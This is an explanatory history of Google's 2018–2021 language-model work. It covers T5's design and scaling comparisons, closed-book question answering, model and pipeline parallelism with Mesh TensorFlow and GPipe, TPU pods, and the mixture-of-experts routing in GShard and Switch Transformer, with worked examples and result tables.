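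The comparison couldn't have revealed few-shot prompting, because every model was fine-tuned before it was scored and nobody tested what the models could do from examples in the input. Raffel and colleagues described how OpenAI had made GPT-2 summarise an article without fine-tuning, by adding "TL;DR:" at the end, but wrote that their own focus was "transfer learning rather than zero-shot learning".

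### Four times the compute

The T5 researchers did take scale seriously. In one experiment, they started with the standard 220-million-parameter model and tried several answers to the question "You were just given 4× more compute. How should you use it?"

| Use of the extra compute | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 83.3 | 71.4 | 27.0 |
| Train four times as long | 85.3 | 74.7 | 27.1 |
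| Double the size, train twice as long | 86.2 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| Make the model four times as large | 85.9 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Combine four separate models | 84.8 | 71.7 | 28.1 |

A larger model usually beat a smaller one that trained for longer, but doubling both size and training time worked about as well as quadrupling size alone. The team also warned that a larger model needs more compute every time somebody fine-tunes or runs it.

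OpenAI's scaling laws came out three months after the T5 paper. Raffel and colleagues had only a handful of scores at one compute budget, not a curve showing how performance changes with scale. Those scores were a good reason to build the next model somewhat larger, but they could not be used to estimate how a model a thousand times the size would perform.

### The 11-billion-parameter model

Google trained the largest T5 with Mesh TensorFlow, its software for spreading a model over many chips. The model had seven times as many parameters as GPT-2 and used roughly a tenth of the compute that GPT-3 would need. It set records on 18 of the 24 measures the team reported.

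T5 averaged 88.9 on SuperGLUE, above the previous record of 84.6 and below the human baseline of 89.8. It beat people by a wide margin on two reading tests, which made Raffel and colleagues suspect that the scoring favored machines. But it scored about 94 percent on tests of cause and effect and of what a pronoun refers to, where people scored 100. It also set no records in translation, perhaps because nearly all of its pre-training text was in English.

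SuperGLUE was meant to be hard for models like T5, but T5 already scored within a point of the human baseline. On that benchmark, a model ten times larger would have had little room to improve on T5's score.

Raffel and colleagues called it "unsurprising but important" that larger models tend to do better, and wrote that "scaling up may continue to be a promising way to achieve better performance". But they put this under the heading "The inconvenience of large models", and went on to call for research into cheaper models rather than propose a much larger T5. They also hoped to get good results without first training on a trillion tokens.

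### A closed-book exam

Four months later, three members of the team found another benefit of size. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) asked T5 factual questions without giving it any text to find the answers in. In pre-training, T5 might have had to complete a sentence about Franklin Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. The researchers fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs and tested whether it could answer questions such as when Roosevelt was born. In its usual form, BERT couldn't take this test because it answers by marking words in a passage, and the test didn't include one.

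Shazeer had suggested the idea and run the first experiments, which showed that larger models scored higher. In the full results, scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, rose steadily with model size.

| Parameters | TriviaQA score |
|---|---|
| 0.22 billion | 29.1 |
| 0.77 billion | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 50.1 |

Each model is nearly four times as large as the one before and scores about 7 points higher. If that pattern had continued to GPT-3's size, the score would have been about 64. This is only a rough extrapolation, and Roberts and colleagues did not make it.

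Additional pre-training in which the gaps always covered names or dates raised the largest model's score to 60.5. GPT-3 beat that score three months later with no fine-tuning.

When T5 couldn't produce the right answer, it often made one up. Asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, it answered "confetti" instead of "warmth". The automatic scoring also marked some acceptable answers wrong, such as an actress's full name where her stage name was expected. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of the answers marked wrong and found that only 62 percent were clear errors.

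Later work supports the link between size and knowledge. Using controlled datasets, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, could store about 22 billion bits.

So by February 2020 Google had its own evidence that a larger model would know more. But Roberts and colleagues noted that a model of 11 billion parameters could be too expensive for many users, and called for more efficient models.

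### Rerunning the comparison

Raffel and Roberts later worked with Wang and others on the test that the T5 study had left out. They trained decoders of 4.8 billion parameters and encoder-decoders of 11 billion, which need about the same compute, and gave them tasks as instructions with no examples. Straight after pre-training to continue text, the left-to-right decoder averaged 44.2 percent on one group of tasks, compared with 39.9 for the encoder-decoder and 32.9 for random guessing. Wang and colleagues left the gap-filling models out of this round because pre-training alone had not made them suitable for prompting.

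Next they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of tasks written as instructions and tested them on other tasks. This time T5's design, an encoder-decoder trained to fill gaps in text, performed best, so the best design depended on whether the models were fine-tuned before the test.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, repeated the comparison at Google DeepMind with modern methods, 1.6 trillion tokens and five model sizes. They trained both designs to continue text, so the comparison did not test T5's gap filling. The scores below are averages, measured with examples in the prompt.

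| Parameters | Encoder-decoder, before fine-tuning | Decoder-only, before fine-tuning | Encoder-decoder, after fine-tuning | Decoder-only, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.5 | 26.2 | 31.2 | 30.1 |
| 1 billion | 27.8 | 32.8 | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| 2 billion | 30.9 | 35.3 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 38.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| 8 billion | 35.1 | 43.4 | 61.3 | 59.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the decoder-only models perform much better at every size except the smallest, where the two designs perform equally well. The T5 comparison used models of about that size, so even if Raffel and colleagues had tried few-shot prompting on them, they would probably have seen no reason to prefer GPT's design.

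After fine-tuning, the two designs perform similarly, and the encoder-decoder runs faster. The decoder's score rose again, to 62.5 at the largest size, when Zhang and colleagues let it read its input in both directions during fine-tuning. This agrees with what the T5 team found in 2019. Zhang and colleagues think the field moved to decoder-only models mainly because GPT succeeded, not because encoder-decoders had failed.

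*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) gives some support to that view. Its encoder-decoder, adapted from a 2-billion-parameter Google Gemma model, beat the original by about 7 percent after instruction tuning and took a similar amount of compute to run.

BERT's design still works well too, for the tasks it was meant for. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matching encoders and decoders on the same text. The encoders were better at classification and search, and the decoders at generating text. On one of the GLUE tests, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion. BERT's smaller version still had 90 million downloads in one month of 2025.

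However, masking alone may not be the best way to train an encoder. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that training a model to predict next tokens first and masked tokens afterwards works better than training it only on masked tokens.

### Was it a detour?

Researchers at the time judged language models by their scores after fine-tuning, and on those scores Google made the better choice with BERT and T5. The two models look like a step away from GPT-3 because Google already had a working decoder in January 2018, yet two years later its best-known language models either couldn't generate text or needed fine-tuning before they were much use.

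The reply is convincing for BERT. Google needed a model that could evaluate existing text and built one, and an encoder like BERT is still better at this than a decoder of the same size.

T5 is harder to explain, because Raffel and colleagues said they wanted to measure "general language learning abilities", which is close to what interested OpenAI. They knew about GPT-2's prompting and chose to study something else. Their results were sound, but their tests did not measure how well a model performed without labelled examples.

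Switching to GPT-style models would not have been very expensive. Wang and colleagues took a single-stack model trained to fill gaps in text and turned it into a left-to-right language model, using 63 percent of the tokens that training from scratch would have needed. This didn't work with a decoder taken from an encoder-decoder model, so Google couldn't have turned T5 into a GPT-style model that way. Still, Google could have used C4 and its experience of training 11 billion parameters for either kind of model. But BERT and T5 did not give Google a result that made prompting look worth the money.

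## How did Google train models too large for one chip?

The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters. At four bytes each, the parameters alone take up 44 gigabytes (GB). Google's best training chip in 2019, the TPU v3, had two cores with 16 GB of memory each.

Training takes far more memory than the parameters alone. At every step the software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how the parameter should change and takes another four bytes. Adam, a common optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes), stores two running averages per parameter, which take eight more bytes and bring the total to 16. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the same total for a slightly different mix of number formats. For 11 billion parameters that comes to 176 GB, the entire memory of eleven TPU v3 cores. Some optimizers store less, but the parameters alone take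 44 GB, and each core has only 16 GB.

The chip must also keep each layer's intermediate results until training has worked backwards through the model. For GPT-2, with only 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that these results take up about 60 GB when the model trains on 32 texts of 1,000 tokens at once. Discarding most of them and recalculating them later cuts the memory to about 8 GB but increases computation by about a third.

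### Why adding chips was not enough

The usual way to train on many chips in 2018 was data parallelism. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, the set of texts used in one training step. The chips then combine their gradients through an allreduce, an exchange in which every chip contributes numbers and receives the sum. Each chip uses that sum to make the same update to its copy.

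Data parallelism makes training faster, but every chip must still hold the whole model. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB GPUs, which rules out even GPT-2. Adding more GPUs doesn't raise that limit. The batch also has to grow with the number of chips, and past a certain size a larger batch can slow down learning.

The alternative is model parallelism, where each chip holds only part of the model. Google Brain published two ways of doing this in November 2018, and the engineers Youlong Cheng and HyoukJoong Lee worked on both.

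### Mesh TensorFlow: cutting up each layer

*Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018), by Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, including three of the transformer's inventors, introduced a language for dividing a model's calculations among chips. A model's data and parameters are tensors, tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The programmer names each tensor dimension, such as "batch" for the texts or "hidden" for the numbers inside a layer, and arranges the chips in a grid, called a mesh, whose dimensions also have names. A short list called the layout then specifies which tensor dimensions to split across which mesh dimensions.

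The transformer's feed-forward network is a good example. It uses one table of parameters to expand a token's numbers into a hidden list and a second table to shrink that list again. If the hidden list has four numbers and the layout splits "hidden" across four chips, each chip stores the part of the first table that produces one of those numbers and can calculate it without communicating with the others.

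For the second multiplication, the chips do need data from each other. If the hidden list is (2, 1, 0, 3), a made-up example, each chip multiplies its one number from that list by its one row of the second table.

| Chip | Hidden number | Row of the second table | Partial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| 3 | 0 | (5, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 6) |

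The correct output, (4, 10), is the sum of the partial results, and no chip has it until an allreduce adds them. The chips have to communicate for this step, but each one stores only a quarter of each table.

If the programmer changes the layout to split "batch" instead of "hidden", the same code runs with ordinary data parallelism. A two-by-two mesh of chips can do both at once. Chips 1 and 2 take the first half of the texts and chips 3 and 4 the second half, while chips 1 and 3 hold the first half of the hidden numbers and chips 2 and 4 the second half. Chip 1 then adds its outputs to chip 2's and its gradients to chip 3's. Shazeer and colleagues showed that with this arrangement, doubling both the batch and the width of the layers allows four times as many chips to be used with the same ratio of communication to calculation.

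JAX, Google's newer software, still uses this idea. In *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026), engineers adapt a current Google model by declaring a mesh of chips and marking how to split each tensor across it. The compiler then adds the communication between chips.

### A language model larger than GPT-2

Shazeer and colleagues used Mesh TensorFlow to train a series of decoder-only language models. They split the vocabulary, the attention heads and each feed-forward network's hidden layer across chips, because every expensive calculation in a transformer involves exactly one of these three. The largest model had 256 attention heads and a feed-forward hidden layer of 262,144 numbers, 128 times as many as in the standard 2017 transformer.

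The model trained on 512 cores of the older TPU v2, arranged as a 16 by 32 mesh. Each batch of 256 texts was divided among the 16 rows, with 16 texts per row. Each core held 1/32 of the model's parameters, or about 0.6 GB. The cores ran at more than half their maximum speed, so communication between them did not slow training severely.

| Parameters | Perplexity, One Billion Word benchmark | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
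|---|---|---|
| 0.14 billion | 35.0 | 8.74 |
| 0.37 billion | 28.9 | 7.44 |
| 1.28 billion | 25.1 | 6.55 |
| 2.48 billion | 24.1 | 6.24 |
| 4.90 billion | 24.0 | 6.01 |

The two columns use different units of text, so scores are comparable only within a column. The previous best single neural network had scored 28.0 on the benchmark. Making the largest model's predictions slightly less confident lowered its score to 23.5, which also beat the best combination of models.

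This was in November 2018, three months before GPT-2, and the model had more than three times as many parameters. On size alone, Google was ahead of OpenAI at building GPT-style models.

But the training run took only 13 hours. At the speed Shazeer and colleagues reported, that is about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. The model went through the benchmark's text ten times, and the last doubling in model size barely improved the score. Shazeer and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text. On Wikipedia, where they had over 5 billion tokens, scores kept improving as the model grew. The obvious next experiment was to train a model of this size on much more text, which is close to what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

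Shazeer and colleagues also had the models continue the words "According to Ray Kurzweil". The smallest called Kurzweil, a futurist and inventor, a "professor of musical economics", and one with 1.28 billion parameters called him "a transplant surgeon and Harvard astrophysicist". The researchers observed that the larger models showed more knowledge of the world. They did not test the models on question answering or any other task, and all the future work they planned was on the software.

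The researchers also trained translation models. The largest, with 2.9 billion parameters, took 22 hours to train on 128 cores and scored a record 43.9 BLEU from English to French, compared with 41.8 for the 2017 transformer. From English to German, with much less training data, it scored 26.7, while a model half its size scored 27.5.

### GPipe: an assembly line of layers

*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) kept each layer whole and put successive groups of layers on successive chips, an approach called pipeline parallelism. A naive version leaves most of the hardware idle, because the second chip can't start until the first has finished, and the first must then wait for all the others.

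GPipe therefore cuts each batch into smaller micro-batches. As soon as the first chip finishes one micro-batch, it passes the results on and starts the next. With three chips and four micro-batches, A to D, the forward pass goes like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | A | B | C | D | idle | idle |
| Chip 2 | idle | A | B | C | D | idle |
| Chip 3 | idle | idle | A | B | C | D |

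Each chip works for four of the six steps. In general, with K chips and M micro-batches, the idle share is

(K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

which is 2/6, or a third, in this example. With 16 micro-batches it falls to 2/18, or 11 percent. The backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse. The chips update their parameters only after the whole batch has gone through, so splitting the model doesn't change what it learns.

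GPipe also saves memory by storing only the intermediate results that pass from one chip to the next and recalculating the rest. This raised the size of the largest image model that would fit on a single TPU v2 core from 82 million parameters to 318 million. Spreading the layers over eight cores raised the limit to 1.8 billion.

The first version of the GPipe paper was about image recognition. Its main result was a 557-million-parameter model that set a record on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. Google released the code in March 2019, and Huang (2019) reported in *Introducing GPipe, an Open Source Library* that, as a demonstration of capacity, 16 TPU v3 cores could hold a transformer language model with 8 billion parameters. The language model in Huang and colleagues' July 2019 revision was for translation. It handled more than 100 languages and had 6 billion parameters in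 128 layers, spread over 16 accelerators.

### What each method costs

Mesh TensorFlow's main drawback is the communication it requires between chips. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, which announced similar software in 2019, describes an efficient version in which each transformer layer needs two allreduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A 128-layer model would need 512 per training step, and the chips can do little else while they wait. A pipeline of 16 chips has only 15 places where data passes from one chip to the next. Huang and colleagues argued that GPipe could therefore work with slower connections between chips.

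GPipe instead has the idle time and the extra computation of recalculating results, which took up to 23 percent of each step in one test. It also works badly if some chips get more work than others, and each layer has to fit on one chip. The published dimensions of Mesh TensorFlow's largest language model imply about 800 million parameters per layer. At the 12 bytes per parameter that GPipe used, one such layer would need nearly 10 GB, but a TPU v2 core had 8 GB.

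Mesh TensorFlow was harder to use than GPipe, which needed only a list of layers. *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020), a survey from outside Google, criticized Mesh TensorFlow because users had to work out the layout themselves and some features had been tested only on accelerators, particularly TPUs. Engineers can combine either method with data parallelism, and for T5 they used Mesh TensorFlow for both model and data parallelism.

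### The pods

All those allreduces were fast enough to be practical because of how Google connected its chips. A TPU pod is a group of racks in which each chip links directly to its neighbors in a grid, and the chips on each edge link to those on the opposite edge. A TPU v2 pod had 256 chips and 512 cores, according to TechTarget, so Shazeer and colleagues' largest mesh was the size of an entire pod.

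A TPU v3 pod had 1,024 chips and a peak speed of more than 100 petaFLOPs, or 10^17 operations per second. *Google's scalable supercomputers for machine learning, Cloud TPU Pods* compared it to one of the world's five fastest supercomputers, though the pod worked with less precise numbers. Stone, who wrote the article, managed the product, so the comparison is partly advertising. But a v3 pod could train BERT in 76 minutes, down from four days on 64 chips in 2018. Raffel and colleagues needed only slices of such pods to train T5.

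Google opened the pods to outside customers in a public beta in May 2019. From then on, another company could in principle rent the same machines and download the same software.

### Did Google lead in 2019?

| Date | Software | Largest language or translation model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Mesh TensorFlow (Google) | 4.9 billion parameters |
| July 2019 | GPipe, revised paper (Google) | 6 billion |
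| By September 2019 | Megatron-LM (NVIDIA) | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Mesh TensorFlow, used for T5 (Google) | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | DeepSpeed with Megatron-LM (Microsoft) | 17 billion |

Google had working tools for training models of several billion parameters most of a year before NVIDIA published its own. NVIDIA described its method as "conceptually similar to Mesh-TensorFlow", but the method needed only a few changes to ordinary code in PyTorch, the main alternative to Google's TensorFlow. NVIDIA split the model over 8 GPUs and used data parallelism across 64 such groups.

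NVIDIA's 512 GPUs sustained 15.1 petaFLOPs, compared with about 6 for Google's 512 TPU v2 cores. NVIDIA also reported training its 8.3-billion-parameter model for 10 days, while Google had trained its 4.9-billion-parameter model for 13 hours. So by September 2019 Google no longer had a clear lead in training large left-to-right language models, although it regained the lead in total parameters with T5 a month later.

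Microsoft reduced the memory needed for data parallelism. *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* explains that each GPU stores only a share of the optimizer state, rather than a full copy, and sends the others what they need. The first release split only the optimizer state, which cut the combined memory for parameters, gradients and optimizer state to about a quarter.

Google's advantage in connecting chips lasted longer than its advantage in software. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two GPU machines, it ran at under 5 percent of the hardware's maximum speed, because the links between machines were much slower than those inside them. A TPU pod had fast links throughout. But Microsoft's DeepSpeed reduced the need to split models this way, and by May 2020 it could run models of 170 billion parameters efficiently on GPUs, at least in speed tests.

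Google therefore led in the ability to train large models in late 2018 and early 2019, but only by months, and it published its methods. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on GPUs in a Microsoft cluster. Brown and colleagues wrote that they split the model both within matrix multiplications and across layers, the approaches used by Mesh TensorFlow and GPipe respectively.

By then memory was no longer the main obstacle for any of these companies. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that even a trillion-parameter model could fit on 1,024 GPUs, but that training it might take more than a year.

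## How did GShard and Switch Transformer reach a trillion parameters?

In January 2017, five months before the transformer, a Google Brain team that included Noam Shazeer and Jeff Dean trained a language model with 137 billion parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion, came more than three years later. But the 2017 model used fewer than one in ten thousand of its parameters on each word, so it needed little enough computation to train on 128 GPUs. GShard and Switch Transformer later applied the same idea to the transformer.

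In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted to add parameters to a model without adding computation. A larger dense model does more computation on every word and also needs more words to train on, so the computation needed to train it rises roughly with the square of its size.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

Their solution was a layer made of many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gate that chooses a few of them for each word. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

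y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

Here x is the word's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight that the gate gives to that expert. The gate multiplies x by a table of learned parameters to get one score per expert. It adds a little random noise to the scores, keeps the highest few and sets the rest to minus infinity. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Nearly all the weights are zero, and the software can skip the experts with zero weight. In most of the language models, each word used four experts of about a million parameters each.

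The experts specialize without being assigned subjects. In a translation model with 2,048 experts, one expert mostly received words about research and innovation, and another received words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". A third expert specialized in the word "a" in phrases about importance or leadership.

The gate learns at the same time as the experts, and this can spoil training. An expert that happens to get more words early on improves faster, so the gate sends it even more. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts without correcting for this, the busiest expert got 17.8 times the average load, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. Adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss reduced the busiest expert's load to 1.14 times the average and the perplexity to 35.6. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because the chip that holds the busiest expert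 can run out of memory while other chips are mostly idle.

Another difficulty is that each expert receives very little text at a time. If the model sends each of 1,000 words to 4 of its 1,000 experts, an expert gets about 4 words, far too few to keep a chip busy. The team therefore gave every chip its own copy of the ordinary layers but kept only one copy of each expert, which processed words from all the chips. Engineers could then add chips and experts together without reducing the number of words per expert.

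The team tested this on 100 billion words from Google's internal news collection. The models in the table all used about the same amount of computation per word, excluding the final step that chooses the next word.

| Experts | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (LSTM) | 0.1 billion | 47.0 |
| 256 | 0.4 billion | 35.3 |
| 4,096 | 4.4 billion | 30.9 |
| 65,536 | 68.9 billion | 28.9 |
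| 131,072 | 137.7 billion | 29.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the first few billion parameters. The next sixteenfold increase in experts lowered perplexity by only 2 points, and the largest model did slightly worse than a model half its size. Shazeer and colleagues thought the largest model might have been too sparse.

They still had a larger goal, "to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion-word corpus", and expected to reach it by adding hardware.

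### How GShard routes tokens

The 2017 experts sat between LSTM layers, which the transformer soon replaced. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) moved them into a transformer for translation. It replaced the feed-forward network in every other layer of an encoder-decoder with up to 2,048 experts, each the same size as an ordinary feed-forward network. The rest of the model stayed dense.

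The experts account for almost all of the parameters. Each expert has two tables of 1,024 by 8,192 numbers, or about 16.8 million parameters. GShard's largest published model had 36 layers, 18 of which contained 2,048 experts each, so its experts had about 618 billion parameters in total (18 × 2,048 × 16.8 million).

GShard sends each token to at most two experts, and each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens, called its capacity. GShard divides a batch into groups and routes each group separately. In a group of S tokens with E experts, each expert has a capacity of 2S/E tokens, which is just enough if the tokens are spread evenly.

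In an example with invented numbers, a group has four tokens and four experts, A to D, so each expert has room for 2 × 4/4 = 2 tokens. The gate's softmax gives these values:

| Token | A | B | C | D | Best expert (weight) | Second expert (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A (0.75) | B (0.25) |
| river | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A (0.75) | C (0.25) |
| bank | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | B (0.625) | A (0.375) |
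| flooded | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | C (0.625) | D (0.375) |

The weights are the two highest gate values, rescaled to add up to 1. For "the", the best expert's weight is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

GShard deals with the best experts first. A takes "the" and "river" and is then full, B takes "bank" and C takes "flooded".

GShard then assigns tokens to their second experts. A second expert with a small weight would hardly affect the output, so GShard uses it only some of the time, with a probability of twice its weight. "The" has a 50 percent chance of also going to B, and "river" has a 50 percent chance of going to C. Suppose that "the" is sent to B but "river" is not sent to C. The output for "the" is then 0.75 times A's result plus 0.25 times B's, while the output for "river" is just 0.75 times A's result. "Bank" can't go to A, because A is full. "Flooded" has a 75 percent chance of going to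 D, which has plenty of room.

If both of a token's experts are full, the token overflows. No expert processes it, and its vector goes on to the next layer unchanged.

To discourage this, GShard adds a small multiple of an auxiliary loss to the ordinary training loss:

auxiliary loss = (1/E) Σ (c_e/S) m_e

For each expert e, c_e is the number of tokens that made it their first choice, so c_e/S is its share of the group. The other term, m_e, is the average gate value that the tokens gave it. In the example, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the average gate values are 0.4, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.15. The loss is

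¼ × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.225 + 0.25 × 0.225 + 0 × 0.15) ≈ 0.078.

With equal shares it would be 0.0625. If every token chose A with complete certainty, it would be 0.25.

Training couldn't use the more obvious penalty, squaring the shares, because a share changes only when some token switches experts. A tiny change to the gate's parameters usually leaves the shares the same, so the penalty would have no useful gradient. The formula instead penalizes each expert's average gate value, which changes smoothly, in proportion to the expert's share. Lowering A's gate value reduces the loss twice as fast as lowering B's, and D's gate value adds nothing to the loss, so training tends to move tokens away from A and toward D.

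### One program for 2,048 cores

Mesh TensorFlow required programmers to rewrite their models in its own language. GShard let them keep their existing code, written as if for a single enormous chip, and add a few annotations. The "replicate" annotation puts a copy of a tensor on every core, and "split" divides a tensor along a chosen dimension. For a mixture-of-experts layer, the programmer splits the tokens by group, replicates the gate's parameters and splits the experts so that each core holds one expert per layer.

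The compiler, which turns the code into instructions for the chips, then works out how to divide the remaining tensors. It also adds the communication between cores. This includes an exchange before each expert layer that sends every token to the cores holding its experts, and another afterward that returns the results.

GShard's compiler produces one program that every core runs on its own portion of the data, so compiling takes about as long for 2,048 cores as for a few. An older approach produced a separate program for each device, which takes far too long with thousands of devices.

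The exchanges take longer as the system grows. When Lepikhin and colleagues went from 128 experts per layer to 2,048, with one core for each, the exchanges' share of the time spent in these layers rose from 16 to 36 percent. Still, a step took only 1.7 times as long with 16 times as many experts.

### A hundred languages into English

The team tested GShard on translation from 100 languages into English, using 13 billion examples that Google had collected from the web. Some languages had billions of examples and others only tens of thousands. The team trained each sparse model on a trillion tokens. For comparison, it also trained a separate model for each language and one dense model for all 100.

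| Model | Layers | Parameters | Average BLEU | Core-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 experts per layer | 12 | 12.5 billion | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 128 experts per layer | 36 | 37 billion | 39.0 | 6.1 |
| 512 experts per layer | 12 | 50 billion | 40.0 | 4.9 |
| 512 experts per layer | 36 | 150 billion | 43.7 | 15.5 |
| 2,048 experts per layer | 12 | 200 billion | 41.3 | 7.5 |
| 2,048 experts per layer | 36 | 600 billion | 44.3 | 22.4 |
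| Dense, all languages | 96 | 2.3 billion | 36.9 | about 235 |
| Dense, one per language | varied | 0.4 billion each | 30.8 | 29 |

The 600-billion-parameter sparse model trained in four days on 2,048 cores, while the dense model for all languages took six weeks on the same number. The sparse model scored more than 7 points higher and used about a tenth of the chip time.

Sparsity probably accounts for only part of that saving. GShard's 1.5 billion active parameters per token are not far below the dense model's 2.3 billion, and both models trained on roughly a trillion tokens, so they did broadly similar amounts of arithmetic. Much of the difference in time presumably came from hardware efficiency, since the dense model used the older GPipe software. GShard's higher score is therefore better evidence that the experts helped than its shorter training time is.

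Adding experts also brought diminishing returns. In the 12-layer models, going from 128 to 512 experts per layer raised the average score by 3.3 points, but going from 512 to 2,048 raised it by only 1.3. In the 36-layer models, the same increases raised it by 4.7 and 0.6 points. Depth mattered too. The 150-billion-parameter model with 36 layers beat the 200-billion-parameter model with 12.

The languages with the most data gained the most from additional experts. The dense model and the smallest sparse model had nearly the same average score, but the dense model did better on the languages with the least data. Those languages depend more on what the model learns from other languages, and a dense model shares all its parameters across all languages.

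Lepikhin and colleagues also tried a 60-layer model with a trillion parameters. Its intermediate results used bfloat16, which takes half the memory of the number format in their other models but keeps only two or three significant digits. Training ran into numerical problems. The team could keep it going with careful manual attention, but they left the results out because other researchers would have had trouble reproducing them.

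### Switch Transformer: one expert per token

Seven months later, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) reported results for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The researchers started from T5, replaced some or all of its feed-forward networks with experts, and sent each token to only one of them.

The 2017 team believed a gate couldn't learn without at least two experts to compare. But with one expert, the layer still multiplies the expert's output by its gate value, so that value affects the model's error and training can adjust it. Sending each token to one expert instead of two halves the space each expert needs for tokens and reduces communication between chips. The gain in speed was modest. On 32 TPU cores, the best model with one expert per token reached a chosen loss in 62.8 hours, while the best with two took 68.7.

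Fedus and colleagues usually saw fewer than 1 percent of tokens overflow. They tried sending those tokens to their second-choice expert, but found no benefit.

Switch Transformer also addressed the instability that had troubled GShard. Training a 32-expert model entirely in bfloat16 failed, but using a more precise number format only inside the gate fixed this with almost no loss of speed. Making the model's random starting parameters smaller than usual removed most of the large variation in early quality between runs. During fine-tuning, when a huge model can easily memorize a small set of examples, 40 percent of the values inside the experts were randomly switched off at each step, compared with 10 percent elsewhere.

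The table shows how well the models filled in gaps in web text after 500,000 training steps. Each of the first three Switch models uses the same amount of computation as the T5 model above it.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 0.2 billion | 0.12 trillion | 1.556 |
| Switch-Base | 7 billion | 0.12 trillion | 1.306 |
| T5-Large | 0.7 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.350 |
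| Switch-Large | 26 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.177 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Adding experts clearly helps when the amount of computation stays the same. Google's announced speed-up of up to seven times came from a comparison with T5-Base, which took seven times as long as a Switch model with 64 experts to reach the same loss. The speed-up over the 11-billion-parameter T5 was four times.

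The trillion-parameter model, Switch-C, used about a seventh as much computation on each text as the largest T5 and still made better predictions. Switch-XXL had a quarter of Switch-C's parameters but predicted even better, because it used seven times as much computation. Switch-XXL's training was unstable, and the team stopped it early. Switch-C trained without trouble, so a huge parameter count did not by itself make training unstable.

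### Knowledge and reasoning after fine-tuning

A lower loss did not always produce better results after fine-tuning. The partly trained Switch-XXL scored 47.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 42.9 for T5 without its extra training on names and dates. But on SuperGLUE, which depends more on reasoning, Switch-XXL scored 87.5, below T5's 89.3.

This test was not entirely fair, because Switch-XXL had trained on only about half as much text as T5. Fedus and colleagues also compared models that had reached the same loss. Among the largest models, the dense ones often did better on SuperGLUE, while the sparse ones seemed to do better on TriviaQA. One exception was ANLI, a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, on which Switch-XXL scored 65.7, far above the previous best of 49.4.

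One plausible explanation is that extra parameters help a model store facts, while reasoning depends more on how much computation the model does per token. The SQuAD results give this some support: Switch-C scored 87.7 and Switch-XXL scored 89.6, despite similar losses. "Switch Transformers" described the relationship as poorly understood.

Idle parameters still need memory. At four bytes each, 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 400 TPU v3 cores. Fedus and colleagues trained small dense models to imitate large sparse ones, which cut the number of parameters by 95 percent or more but kept only about 30 percent of the sparse models' improvement. Google released the Switch models' code and trained parameters, so the difficulty for outsiders was finding enough hardware to run the largest ones.

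### Were these models larger than GPT-3?

They had more parameters, but did far less work on each token. The figures for the last three models come from Patterson and colleagues.

| Model | Total parameters | Share used per token | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 2017 model | 137 billion | 0.007% | 0.01 billion |
| GShard | 619 billion | 0.25% | 1.5 billion |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 billion | 0.10% | 1.5 billion |
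| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 100% | 175 billion |

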